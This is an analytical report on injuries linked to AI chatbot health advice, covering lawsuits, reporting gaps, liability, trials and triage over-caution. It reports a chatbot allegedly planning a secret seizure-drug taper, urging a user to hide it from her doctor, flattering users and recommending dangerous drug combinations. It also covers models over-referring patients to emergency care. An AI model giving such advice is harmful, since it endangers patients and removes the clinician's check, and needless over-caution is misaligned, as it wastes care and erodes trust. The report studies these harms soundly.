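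According to the complaint, GPT-4o gave her a plan to reduce the dose to zero over about 25 days, starting on 16 January 2026. She had a doctor's appointment on 29 January. ChatGPT allegedly advised her not to mention the reduction and praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug. She died on or about 12 February, about two days after the plan would have reached zero.

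*Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) describes an earlier exchange, first reported by the New York Times, about an antidepressant. Wan asked whether she and the chatbot could cut the pills without telling the doctor, and it replied, "yes, you can absolutely do that." It called this "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term that several medical professionals told the newspaper they had never heard.

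The medical examiner gave Wan's cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). Doctors use this term when someone with epilepsy dies suddenly and they find no other explanation. SUDEP often follows a seizure, but the diagnosis doesn't require a witnessed seizure, so reports that Wan died of a seizure are more specific than the official finding.

A test after her death found 0.64 micrograms of lamotrigine per millilitre of blood. The laboratory's usual range is 3 to 14, so her level was about a fifth of the lower limit. Drug levels can change after death, but the result is good evidence that she had cut the dose.

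The drug's US label recommends reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks, by about half each week. The 25-day plan was slower than that, so its speed is weaker evidence against ChatGPT than it might seem. But the label's schedule is for stopping the drug safely when there is good reason to stop. The greater danger was that someone with severe epilepsy was giving up her medicine and hiding it from the person treating her.

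The causal link is stronger here than in any of the other lawsuits. Losing a seizure drug's protection is known to be dangerous, the blood test supports the claim that she reduced the drug, and the timing fits. The main doubt is what would have happened otherwise. Dupré reports that her medicines had become less effective around 2021 and she began having near-daily seizures, so her risk may have been high even on the full dose. She also had her own reasons for wanting to stop.

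Pusateri called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and told the New York Times that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about a day after Wan died.

Wan already had the pills, so no one else controlled how many she took. Her doctor was the last person who could have caught the mistake, but the alleged advice to keep quiet removed that check too.

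### Two more lawsuits against OpenAI

In May 2026 the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, sued OpenAI over his death from an accidental overdose the year before. *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose* (Ticong, 2026) reports their account that he asked ChatGPT questions he was afraid to ask elsewhere. They allege that it recommended increasingly dangerous amounts and combinations of drugs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it continues to work on ChatGPT's safety. If he took a combination because ChatGPT described it as safe, the link between the advice and his death is direct. But someone who already plans to take drugs may do so whatever the answer is, and without the full chat history it is hard to tell which advice he followed and which he asked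 for after taking the drugs.

David Rosenthal, aged 39, sued in October. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, he alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He went to hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it. His causal claim is the weakest of the group because he was asking about mental health treatment from the start, so a worsening illness could explain both his heavy reliance on ChatGPT and his hospital stay.

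| Case | Is the AI's answer known? | What the person did | Link between action and harm | Link between AI and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bromide poisoning | No, only the patient's account | Ate sodium bromide | Very strong | Moderate |
| Transient ischaemic attack | In outline | Waited | Moderate | Moderate |
| Winters | Yes, in lawyers' quotations | Stayed at home in a recliner | Moderate to strong | Moderate |
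| Wan | Yes, in lawyers' and reporters' accounts | Stopped a seizure drug | Strong | Moderate to strong |
| Nelson | In part | Took a combination of drugs | Strong | Uncertain |
| Rosenthal | In part | Chose and dosed medications | Weak | Uncertain |

These ratings are judgments, and a trial could change any of the last four.

The lawsuits are a poor sample of the injuries that AI health answers cause. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. Winters used ChatGPT for a year before he fell ill. Their complaints describe a chatbot that agreed with and flattered them over months, which is a different problem from a mostly reliable system that makes one rare mistake. Someone who read a single wrong sentence above a page of search results, stayed at home and had a stroke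 would have very little text to cite in a lawsuit.

OpenAI is right that the model is gone, and newer models may well refuse to plan a secret taper. In April 2025 the company also withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o overly agreeable, but Winters's conversations about the recliner took place that June and July, so withdrawing the update did not solve the problem. He sued a year after his embolism, and Wan's parents sued more than eight months after her death. If that is typical, most injuries from models released in the second half of 2026 would not have reached a court yet, so the lack of lawsuits about those models is weak evidence that they are safe.

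### Why nobody can calculate an injury rate

Calculating how often AI health answers injure people requires a count of injuries and a count of answers, and the public has neither. DeVerna and colleagues argue that the missing count of injuries is the more serious problem. A wrong AI answer usually leaves no record that a doctor, regulator or researcher can examine. By contrast, bad advice from a clinician leaves an entry in the patient's chart, harm from a drug can be reported to a regulator, and a misleading advertisement stays where officials can see it.

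They give two reasons why it is hard to trace an injury back to a chatbot's answer. Only the company that runs the chatbot can see its users' conversations, and a fluent wrong answer gives the user no reason to complain, so the error stays hidden. They add that the people least likely to appear in the records, such as those with little access to follow-up care, are among those who rely on chatbots most.

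Their claim that no record exists outside the platform is a little too strong. Winters's lawyers have his messages, and his medical file mentions the chatbot. But the file shows how easily the chatbot's role can go unrecorded. An occupational therapist wrote of "unreliable, inaccurate, and/or incomplete information from ChatGPT", while a doctor wrote only that Winters was "self-diagnosed from the internet". A researcher searching hospital records for the word "ChatGPT" would find only the therapist's note.

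An example with invented numbers shows how few injuries might reach the published record. Suppose AI answers seriously injure 10,000 people. One in five suspects a connection (2,000), a quarter of those tell a doctor (500), and doctors write it down in a fifth of those cases (100). If one in 100 of those notes becomes a journal article, there will be a single published case report. Readers couldn't tell from that report alone whether there had been 10,000 injuries or only one.

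Counts can also include deaths that chatbots did not cause. Even if only 1 in 1,000 of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week would die in a given year regardless of its answers, nearly 6,000 would die in an average week, many of them after asking about the illness that killed them. Some families would find errors in the chat history. Such coincidences will become more common as more people use chatbots, even if the answers are harmless.

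### Could a survey count the injuries?

Surveys of clinicians don't fully make up for the missing records. Asking clinicians whether they have seen a patient harmed by AI advice shows how many clinicians have seen a case, rather than how many patients were harmed. Winters met paramedics, intensive care doctors and occupational therapists, and several of them could truthfully answer yes about him. Clinicians who remember a striking case may also be more likely to respond. If the survey asks whether they have "ever" seen a case, the figure can only rise over time, even if the problem is shrinking. Surveys also miss patients who never mentioned a chatbot to their clinicians, which lowers the count.

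Patient surveys have a different problem, which is that serious injuries are rare. The Pew survey included only about 1,190 people who use chatbots for health. If AI answers seriously injured 1 in 10,000 users a year, a survey of that size would include, on average, 0.12 injured people. If 1% of the uninjured users ticked the wrong box or blamed the chatbot for an unrelated illness, there would be about 12 false reports, a hundred times as many. Surveys also miss people who died and people who don't know that an answer misled them.

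Surveys are therefore better at measuring common steps in the chain, such as skipping a visit, than at counting injuries.

A hospital study would be more informative. Researchers could ask every patient who arrives late with a stroke or heart attack what they consulted before coming in, and ask for permission to read any chatbot conversations. They would need to ask patients who arrived promptly the same questions. If the late patients had used chatbots no more often than the prompt ones, and had received similar advice, the chatbots would probably not be causing much delay. Even this study would miss people who died at home.

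### How drug-safety reporting works

DeVerna and colleagues want authorities to collect and investigate harmful AI exchanges as they do adverse events from medicines. In the US, patients and doctors can report a suspected side effect to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. A single report proves little, since the patient might have fallen ill anyway, but many reports together may reveal a pattern that no single doctor could have seen.

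Such a system does not produce an injury rate either. Many people never report, and the reports don't show how many others took the drug without trouble. Analysts get around this by comparing reports with one another. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

**PRR = (share of reports about this product that involve the problem) ÷ (share of reports about other products that involve it)**

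Suppose a future register holds 200 reports about one chatbot and 1,000 about others. If 40 of the first group (20%) and 50 of the second (5%) involve someone stopping a prescribed drug, the ratio of these shares is 4. That would be a good reason to examine how the chatbot answers questions about stopping medicines, but it would not show that the chatbot is more dangerous overall. News coverage could also distort the ratio. After the reports about Wan, for example, more families might think to report a case involving ChatGPT and a seizure drug.

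Harm from AI answers is also harder to report than harm from pills. A patient usually knows which drug they took, and every tablet in the packet is the same. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, and the company may have replaced the model by the time anyone gets ill. A useful report would need the conversation, the date and the model version, and many people who read an AI summary in their search results couldn't supply any of these.

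An incomplete register could still be useful. Ten similar reports about one kind of question could be enough for a company to find and fix a systematic error, whatever the true number of injuries.

### Transcripts, reporting duties and research access

The simplest remedy is to let people see and share their own conversations. DeVerna and colleagues call for a right of access, so that a patient could reconstruct a harmful exchange and show it to a clinician. ChatGPT users can already read and download the chats saved in their accounts, and EU data-protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Gaps remain for deleted chats, conversations without an account, search summaries that change from day to day, and patients too ill to log in. Relatives may also struggle to get the records of someone who has died. For other patients, it would help if doctors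 asked what they had read and recorded it in their notes.

Companies could also disclose how their models handle health questions and which exchanges they have flagged internally, as DeVerna and colleagues propose. OpenAI has measured something similar. Its internal analysis, according to ArentFox Schiff, found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of active users each week, or some 560,000 people. An equivalent figure for health advice might be the share of users who say they are stopping a prescribed drug and get instructions instead of a warning.

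The AI company has a record of the conversation and the hospital has a record of the admission, but neither has both. A company that reports on itself also decides what counts as harm, and DeVerna and colleagues don't expect firms to publicise cases against their own interest.

They therefore want independent researchers to have continuing access to the systems people actually use, in every language those systems serve. EU law already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to data, but they note that compliance has fallen well short. Health conversations are among the most private records a person can have, and a leak from a database that linked them to medical files could do serious harm. Asking patients to donate their chat histories to a study would avoid much of that risk, but the study would miss those who refuse.

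Voluntary steps would be quicker than legislation. DeVerna and colleagues think platforms could adopt most of their proposals now, and describe the harms as "invisible by choice rather than necessity." Their argument is persuasive about reporting and access to transcripts, but less so about injured readers who never suspect the AI's answer, because no disclosure rule can make them come forward.

### Liability in the US

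When a doctor's advice injures a patient, malpractice law determines who is responsible. DeVerna and colleagues want legislators to extend that liability to chatbots used for medical guidance. They also want Congress to remove any protection companies have under Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. It is unsettled whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answer, because the company's model generates the text but the user's prompt shapes it.

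Meanwhile, plaintiffs are treating chatbots as defective products. Winters brought eight claims, including defective design, failure to warn and the unauthorised practice of medicine. Wan's parents also argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Nelson's parents rely partly on a California law that bars AI from implying that its medical advice comes from someone with a licence. That law may be a poor fit for a chatbot that gives detailed doses without being presented as a doctor. The complaint is more straightforward in Pennsylvania's May 2026 suit against Character.AI, whose chatbots allegedly claimed to be licensed professionals.

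The Superior Court of California is handling several of the cases together. Its February 2026 document, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, lists five suits against OpenAI, and ArentFox Schiff reports that Winters's case has joined them. The firm counts more than 24 suits against chatbot developers in 18 months. That total doesn't measure injuries from health answers, because it includes cases such as that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide and whose parents say ChatGPT made him psychologically dependent on it.

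Lawsuits can produce records that no other source provides, because a court can order a company to hand over conversations and internal safety tests. But many cases end in private settlements, which leave the legal questions open. Character.AI and Google reportedly settled with five families in January.

Winters also wants ChatGPT to end a conversation when someone needs immediate medical help and to refuse all diagnosis and treatment advice, and he wants OpenAI to suspend its health product until outside auditors have examined it. OpenAI opened that product to all US adults the day after he sued. Refusing all such advice might have sent Winters to a doctor sooner, but it would also withhold useful answers. Pusateri made a similar point when he warned against "getting in the way" of useful tools. A narrower order, covering emergencies and unsupervised changes to prescribed drugs, would address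 what allegedly happened to Winters and Wan while withholding far fewer useful answers.

### Liability in the EU and the Munich ruling

The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form and to label some of it for the public. These labels show where a text came from, but they don't help record injuries or compensate the people injured.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is more relevant because it treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence, and in some technically complex cases can presume that a defect caused the injury unless the company shows otherwise. That could help someone who cannot examine the model. But the directive does not treat information, such as the contents of an e-book, as a product, so companies may argue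 that a wrong health answer is information rather than a software defect.

DeVerna and colleagues describe a May 2026 ruling in which the Regional Court of Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false claims that its AI Overviews had made about particular publishers. The court reasoned that an Overview evaluates, combines and rewrites existing material into new statements, so those statements are Google's own and fall outside the protections for ordinary search results. It also held that Google remains responsible for the results even if it tells users to verify them.

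DeVerna and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to any chatbot that answers a health question. If other courts agree, a company could not avoid responsibility just by saying its product is no substitute for a doctor. But the ruling is preliminary and contested, and it concerned reputations rather than health.

The publishers also had a much easier case to bring. They could read the false statements, knew at once they were false, and needed only a court order to stop them. An injured reader has to discover that the answer was wrong, still have a copy of it, and prove that following it caused the harm. Liability therefore gives companies much more reason to prevent errors that leave this kind of evidence, such as a written plan for stopping a seizure drug, than to prevent a missing warning in a search summary that nobody saved.

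## Compared with what people would otherwise do

The harm chain measures gross harm, the injuries that follow from wrong answers. Net harm is how many more injuries happen than would have happened if people had not used the AI. If people would otherwise have had worse advice, net harm can be negative even when gross harm is large.

For most people the alternative is a search engine. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people and found that 98% used search engines for health information, 68% used health websites and 21% used chatbots. Some people may be switching to AI. *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Flashman, 2026) reports that participants at patient safety workshops in October kept mentioning patients who now ask AI what they once asked Google. Other people would ask a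 relative, post on a forum, wait for the symptom to pass, or see a clinician, who may also be wrong.

People who rely on their own judgment often misjudge how urgent a health problem is. *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço et al., 2026) cites research in which laypeople chose the right level of care 47% to 62% of the time and missed 8% of critical situations.

### A chatbot that injures some people and protects more

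In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people with a dangerous illness ask a chatbot whether they need medical care, and everyone who delays getting it is harmed.

| | Get care in time with the chatbot | Delay with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Would have got care in time without it | 620 | 80 |
| Would have delayed without it | 180 | 120 |

Without the chatbot, 300 people delay care, compared with 200 with it. If a wrong answer came before each of those 200 delays, gross harm is 200 injuries. But the chatbot caused only 80 of those delays and prevented 180 others, so net harm is 80 − 180 = −100 injuries.

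A hospital that interviewed the 200 would find a wrong answer in every case, but it would have no reason to interview the 180, because they arrived early and did well. Case reports and lawsuits therefore can't show whether AI increases or reduces harm overall.

The company may also still owe something to the 80 people who were injured, even though there were 100 fewer injuries overall, because the benefit went to other people. A surgeon who has saved many lives still has to answer for a careless operation, and many countries compensate people injured by vaccines, although vaccination prevents far more illness than it causes. The company might also have protected the 180 while injuring fewer than 80 people, for example by adding a warning.

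The 80 could still struggle in court. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the injury. If nothing else distinguishes the 200 injured people, each has a 40% chance of being one of the 80, so all 200 could lose.

### The Bean trial

The best test of net effects so far is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026), a randomised trial that compared chatbots with whatever people would normally use.

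The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors had written ten scenarios with symptoms, medical history and details of daily life. The conditions ranged from a common cold to gallstones and bleeding around the brain. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes one scenario in which a young man gets a severe headache after a night out, and another in which a new mother is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as treating themselves at home, seeing a GP or calling an ambulance.

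One group used GPT-4o, another used Llama 3 and a third used Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which mostly meant Google, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The results below come from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* and Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026).

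| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | About 43% |
| People using their usual methods | 47% | About 43% |

Chatbot users were significantly worse than the control group at identifying the condition, and no better or worse at choosing what to do. That choice matters more for safety, since someone who goes to hospital mistaken about their condition can still get the right treatment.

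More than half of the chatbot users chose the wrong next step, and the control group did so just as often. Without that comparison, the number of bad decisions made after talking to a chatbot would have looked alarming. Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the trial, warned that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous", but by the same measure, so can looking them up.

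Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal harm, though. People who mostly err by staying at home when they need care will suffer more injuries than people who mostly err by going to hospital unnecessarily. The trial could not measure injuries because none of its participants were ill.

### Where the conversations broke down

The models named at least one relevant condition in 65% to 73% of the conversations. So 22 to 30 percentage points of the drop from 94.9% came from conversations in which the model never named one. At least another 30 points came from users leaving a relevant condition that the model had named out of their final answer.

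The early losses came largely from incomplete descriptions. One participant reported severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but left out how bad they were, where they were and how often they came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the scenario was about gallstones.

People may be especially brief with machines. *Incomplete Symptom Reporting to AI May Affect Health Assessments, Study Suggests* (Mishra, 2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote about common conditions such as headaches. They gave less detail when they thought an AI would read the description than when they thought a doctor would.

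Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described the same headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. One wrote that it had come on suddenly and was the worst headache ever, and the chatbot advised going to the emergency room. The other called it terrible but didn't mention how it began. The chatbot suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark room and painkillers.

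The missing detail matters because a sudden, extremely severe headache is a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. But even without it, the chatbot had enough information to ask a question, because a stiff neck with sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis. Andrew Bean, the lead researcher, doesn't think users should have to write the perfect message, and argues that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do.

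The later losses occurred because the chatbots often mixed good and bad suggestions, and users struggled to tell them apart. A reply that lists migraine, tension headache and brain haemorrhage may include the right answer, but the reader still has to decide which one fits.

Even when given the full scenario, the models identified the right next step only 56.3% of the time, so a participant who described everything perfectly and followed the advice exactly would still have chosen wrongly in more than four cases out of ten.

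Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise that the models' performance "alone" is somewhat misleading, because people with relevant expertise had probably written the queries. The 94.9% is best understood as a model's performance on complete, well-organised descriptions, which few patients could write.

### Do newer models do better?

All three models are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had retired the tested model and that current models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. According to *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026), the company also says its free default model now does about as well as its most advanced ones on OpenAI's own health tests.

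No published trial appears to have repeated the comparison with newer models and a control group using its usual methods. The closest large study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), tested five versions of a Google chatbot on 13,917 Fitbit users who had symptoms of their own. The chatbot used Gemini 2.0 Flash, also an old model now, but the experiment tested the remedy that Bean recommends.

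One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving their final list of possible diagnoses, and their lists were on average about 28% more accurate. Accuracy differed little whether the chatbot asked the standard questions that medical students learn or made up its own.

In roughly three quarters of cases, the interviewing versions included the diagnosis that the participant later reported from a clinician. Breda and colleagues gave credit if the right condition was anywhere in a list of five. They did not test whether people picked out the right one or made a better decision. Their figure is therefore comparable to the 65% to 73% of conversations in the Bean trial in which the model named a relevant condition, not to the trial's 34.5%, which measures something different.

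More recent models also seem good at correcting a dangerous plan when a user mentions it. In the small July 2026 test by Hua and colleagues, simulated patients said they planned to do things like sleep off their symptoms or massage a calf that might contain a blood clot. Without special instructions, the models corrected the plan in 8 of 9 runs, but a real patient might never mention it.

A repeat of the Bean trial would also need a different kind of control group. People who look up a symptom on Google today usually see an AI Overview first, so a group using its "usual methods" would be using AI too.

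### When AI advice improved care

The study by Cotte and colleagues is unusual because it tracked what patients did. Between November 2023 and October 2024, 1,470 adults used a symptom checker from the company Ada Health in the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health network. They said what care they planned to get, answered questions about their symptoms, read a report with likely conditions and advice, and then said what care they now planned to get. The researchers used medical records and an email survey to find out where the patients went.

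Three senior CUF doctors later judged what level of care each patient had needed. Among 382 patients with non-emergency problems, 29.8% had originally planned to get the right level of care, and 64.4% ended up getting it. The doctors were able to assess 29 people who gave up a planned emergency visit, and judged that 27 of them had been right to do so.

It is less clear that the AI's advice caused the improvement. Right after reading the report, only 35.3% of patients with complete ratings planned the right care, up from 30.0%. Most of the gain came later, after the app showed them buttons for booking care, such as a video consultation. After the assessment, more people planned to see a specialist than before, but far fewer saw one, and many went to primary care instead. This suggests that the booking options accounted for much of the gain, or that people couldn't get the specialist appointment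 they wanted.

The study had no control group, and the researchers could establish what happened to only 721 of the 1,470 participants. Among people with complete data, 13.4% had planned an emergency visit and 21.2% made one, though some of those who went may have needed to.

Ada's product asks structured questions and connects directly to a clinic, so the results may not apply to an ordinary chatbot. They do show how a health system can provide a safeguard after the advice, since most of these patients went on to see a clinician.

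Some patients credit a chatbot with a diagnosis that doctors had missed. In 2023 the US television programme *Today* reported on a boy with chronic pain who had seen 17 doctors in three years. His mother copied his MRI notes into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, and a neurosurgeon confirmed it. Such stories have the same weakness as the lawsuits, because people tend to tell them when the outcome is striking. Families who spent months on tests because of a wrong suggestion are less likely to share their experience.

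Chatbots can also help people understand what a doctor has already found. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies of mostly older models. In one, patients' comprehension of pathology reports rose from 5.23 to 7.98 out of 10 when GPT-4 simplified them. Many patients can't follow the original report, so even an imperfect explanation may be an improvement. None of the ten studies was a randomised trial.

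### People without a doctor

The case that AI health information helps people is strongest for those who can't get care. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) describes a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that treats the growing use of chatbots as a symptom of poor access to healthcare. Tanatarova's *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (2026) links to a KFF poll in which lower-income adults were more likely to give cost and access as reasons for turning to social media or AI.

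People who can't easily see a doctor are less likely to have one check a chatbot's answer, but if their alternative is a web search or nothing, the chatbot doesn't have to be as good as a doctor to help them. A person who could easily see a doctor and asks a chatbot instead gives up something better. The same chatbot could therefore reduce injuries in the first group and increase them in the second.

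*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that China has 2.77 general practitioners per 10,000 people, compared with 12.8 in Western Europe. The researchers tested a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces, most of them in rural areas. Everyone used the chatbot, and half also watched short lessons on how to talk to it. Those who watched the lessons showed more awareness of their health needs in their conversations, with an average score of 2.95, compared with 2.34 for those who didn't.

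About 82% of participants considered the chatbot more useful than their current primary care. Li and colleagues also report no unsafe or invented answers. General chatbots have done far worse in other tests, though the difference may partly reflect how Li and colleagues graded the answers.

The trial can't show whether the chatbot improved anyone's health compared with usual care. The researchers wanted a usual-care group but couldn't arrange one, because there were too few doctors and clinics were reluctant to record their consultations. So the net effect is hardest to measure in places with few doctors, where a chatbot could help most.

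### How often clinicians are wrong

Clinicians make many mistakes too. Singh, Meyer and Thomas estimated in 2014 that about 5% of US adults, or 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year, and that about half of these errors could be harmful. They combined three studies that reviewed medical records for missed opportunities to make the right diagnosis in time.

Error rates are higher for dangerous diseases. In 2023 Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated that US clinicians miss or misdiagnose about 11% of such cases on average, ranging from 1.5% of heart attacks to 62% of spinal abscesses. They also estimated that about 795,000 people a year die or become permanently disabled as a result, though this figure depends on many assumptions.

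The 5% of adults is not directly comparable with the 5% of answers that Draelos and colleagues found unsafe from the safest chatbot they tested, because the first is a share of people per year and the second is a share of answers. At a 5% rate, someone who asks a chatbot five questions a month would get three unsafe answers a year. Most of those answers would do no damage, whereas record reviewers count a clinician's error only after looking at what happened to the patient.

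Clinicians and chatbots also start with different information. A doctor can examine the patient, order a blood test and change their mind at the next visit. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made from the referral letter and interview matched the final one in 66 cases. The doctors changed the other 14 diagnoses later, once they had more information.

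Researchers can give clinicians and a chatbot the same information, but that takes away much of what makes a clinician useful. Breda and colleagues had clinicians read 517 conversations in which the chatbot had asked the questions, then write their own lists of possible diagnoses. These clinicians couldn't ask their own questions or examine anyone. Other clinicians, who didn't know who had written each list, ranked the chatbot's list best in more than half of cases, compared with the third expected by chance. The chatbot's lists were also more likely to contain the reported diagnosis. The clinicians who wrote lists did about as well as the chatbot when they felt confident in their own list, but significantly worse when they felt neutral or unsure. Missing information doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because the raters preferred the chatbot's lists most strongly in the conversations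 they considered highest in quality.

The study used clinicians' diagnoses as the right answers, but participants reported these themselves, and some may have been wrong. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported a diagnosis. That group would leave out people who never saw a clinician, perhaps because the chatbot had reassured them.

Sumant Ranji, a patient safety specialist at the University of California, San Francisco, argues that human clinicians are still better at real triage because much of their training is in diagnosing from incomplete information. In *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, he concludes that patients should not use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage. That is good advice for people who can call a nurse or doctor, but it is less helpful for those who would otherwise search the web, since the Bean trial found that chatbots led to equally good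 decisions about what to do.

### The cost of too much caution

A chatbot could avoid missing emergencies by sending everyone to hospital, and some ChatGPT models tend in that direction. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 real cases that people had described online, giving each model every case ten times. Two cases needed emergency care, 30 needed a non-urgent visit and 13 needed only self-care.

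The most accurate model, o1-mini, chose the right level of care 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. Self-care cases accounted for 70% of all errors. Even the model that did best on those cases recommended self-care only 48% of the time.

GPT-5.2 with reasoning made 217 errors in 450 answers, and 216 of them recommended too much care. Only 130 of its answers were about self-care cases, so at least 86 of the over-cautious answers recommended an emergency department for a patient who needed an ordinary appointment. That is at least 29% of its answers about such patients. In the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health also recommended too much care more often than too little.

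Needless visits take time and money, and they can lead to tests and treatments that carry risks. Suppose 10,000 people ask about a symptom and 10 of them have an emergency. One chatbot sends all 10 to hospital, along with 2,000 others. A less cautious one sends 9 of the 10, along with 500 others. The first chatbot catches one more emergency but causes 1,500 more needless visits. That may be worth it for a suspected stroke, but probably not for a sore throat. Frequent false alarms could also lead people to ignore the advice.

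Cotte and colleagues cite research in which laypeople without any help overestimated the urgency in 65% of cases. A chatbot that overestimates the urgency for half of its users might still reduce needless visits.

Kopka and colleagues made the models less cautious by asking them ten times and following the least urgent answer. Accuracy rose by an average of 4 percentage points, and by 14 points for self-care cases. But this rule can also cause missed emergencies, and the test included only two emergencies, so it could barely detect that danger. GPT-5 had missed an emergency in a few of its attempts, and under this rule a single miss in ten is enough to keep the patient at home.

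Refusing to answer does harm that is easy to overlook, because people fall back on what they would have done without the chatbot. If the chatbot in the invented example had refused to advise all 1,000 people, it would have injured no one with a wrong answer. But 300 people instead of 200 would have delayed seeing a doctor, unless the refusal itself persuaded some of them to go.

### Patient communities

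Some people take an AI answer to other patients before they act on it. *Catch the Patient, Not the AI* (He, 2026) examines 337 discussions that mention AI on House086, a Chinese forum for people with lymphoma and their families, which has more than 166,000 members. The people who brought up AI mostly used it to explain medical information, and about one in six of them felt overwhelmed by what it told them.

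In one discussion, a frightened patient asked for urgent help after a chatbot gave an alarming interpretation of their medical reports. Members looked at screenshots of the reports, reassured the patient and made practical suggestions. Only one mentioned that the AI might have misread the numbers.

Members usually responded to the person's medical question or distress and did not discuss the AI answer, even when asked to help compare it with other sources. When they did discuss it, they were more often cautious than approving. They rarely checked it for factual errors, and more often reminded the person that it was only one opinion among several.

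This can still protect the patient. Someone who gets a sound reading of their test results from experienced members doesn't need to know exactly where the chatbot went wrong. Members who have had the same treatment may also notice that a warning is missing when a newly diagnosed patient would not. In the harm chain, the forum lowers *a* more than *m*, because people may drop a bad plan without recognising the error behind it.

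The protection is only partial, because other patients can be wrong too and the forum helps only people who post there before acting. Rare conditions may have no active forum. The study has a single author, who used a language model to classify the discussions and checked the results, but no second person coded the discussions independently.

Members seldom identify the AI's mistake, so they also post few corrections that a developer could use. The next patient with a similar report may get the same alarming interpretation.
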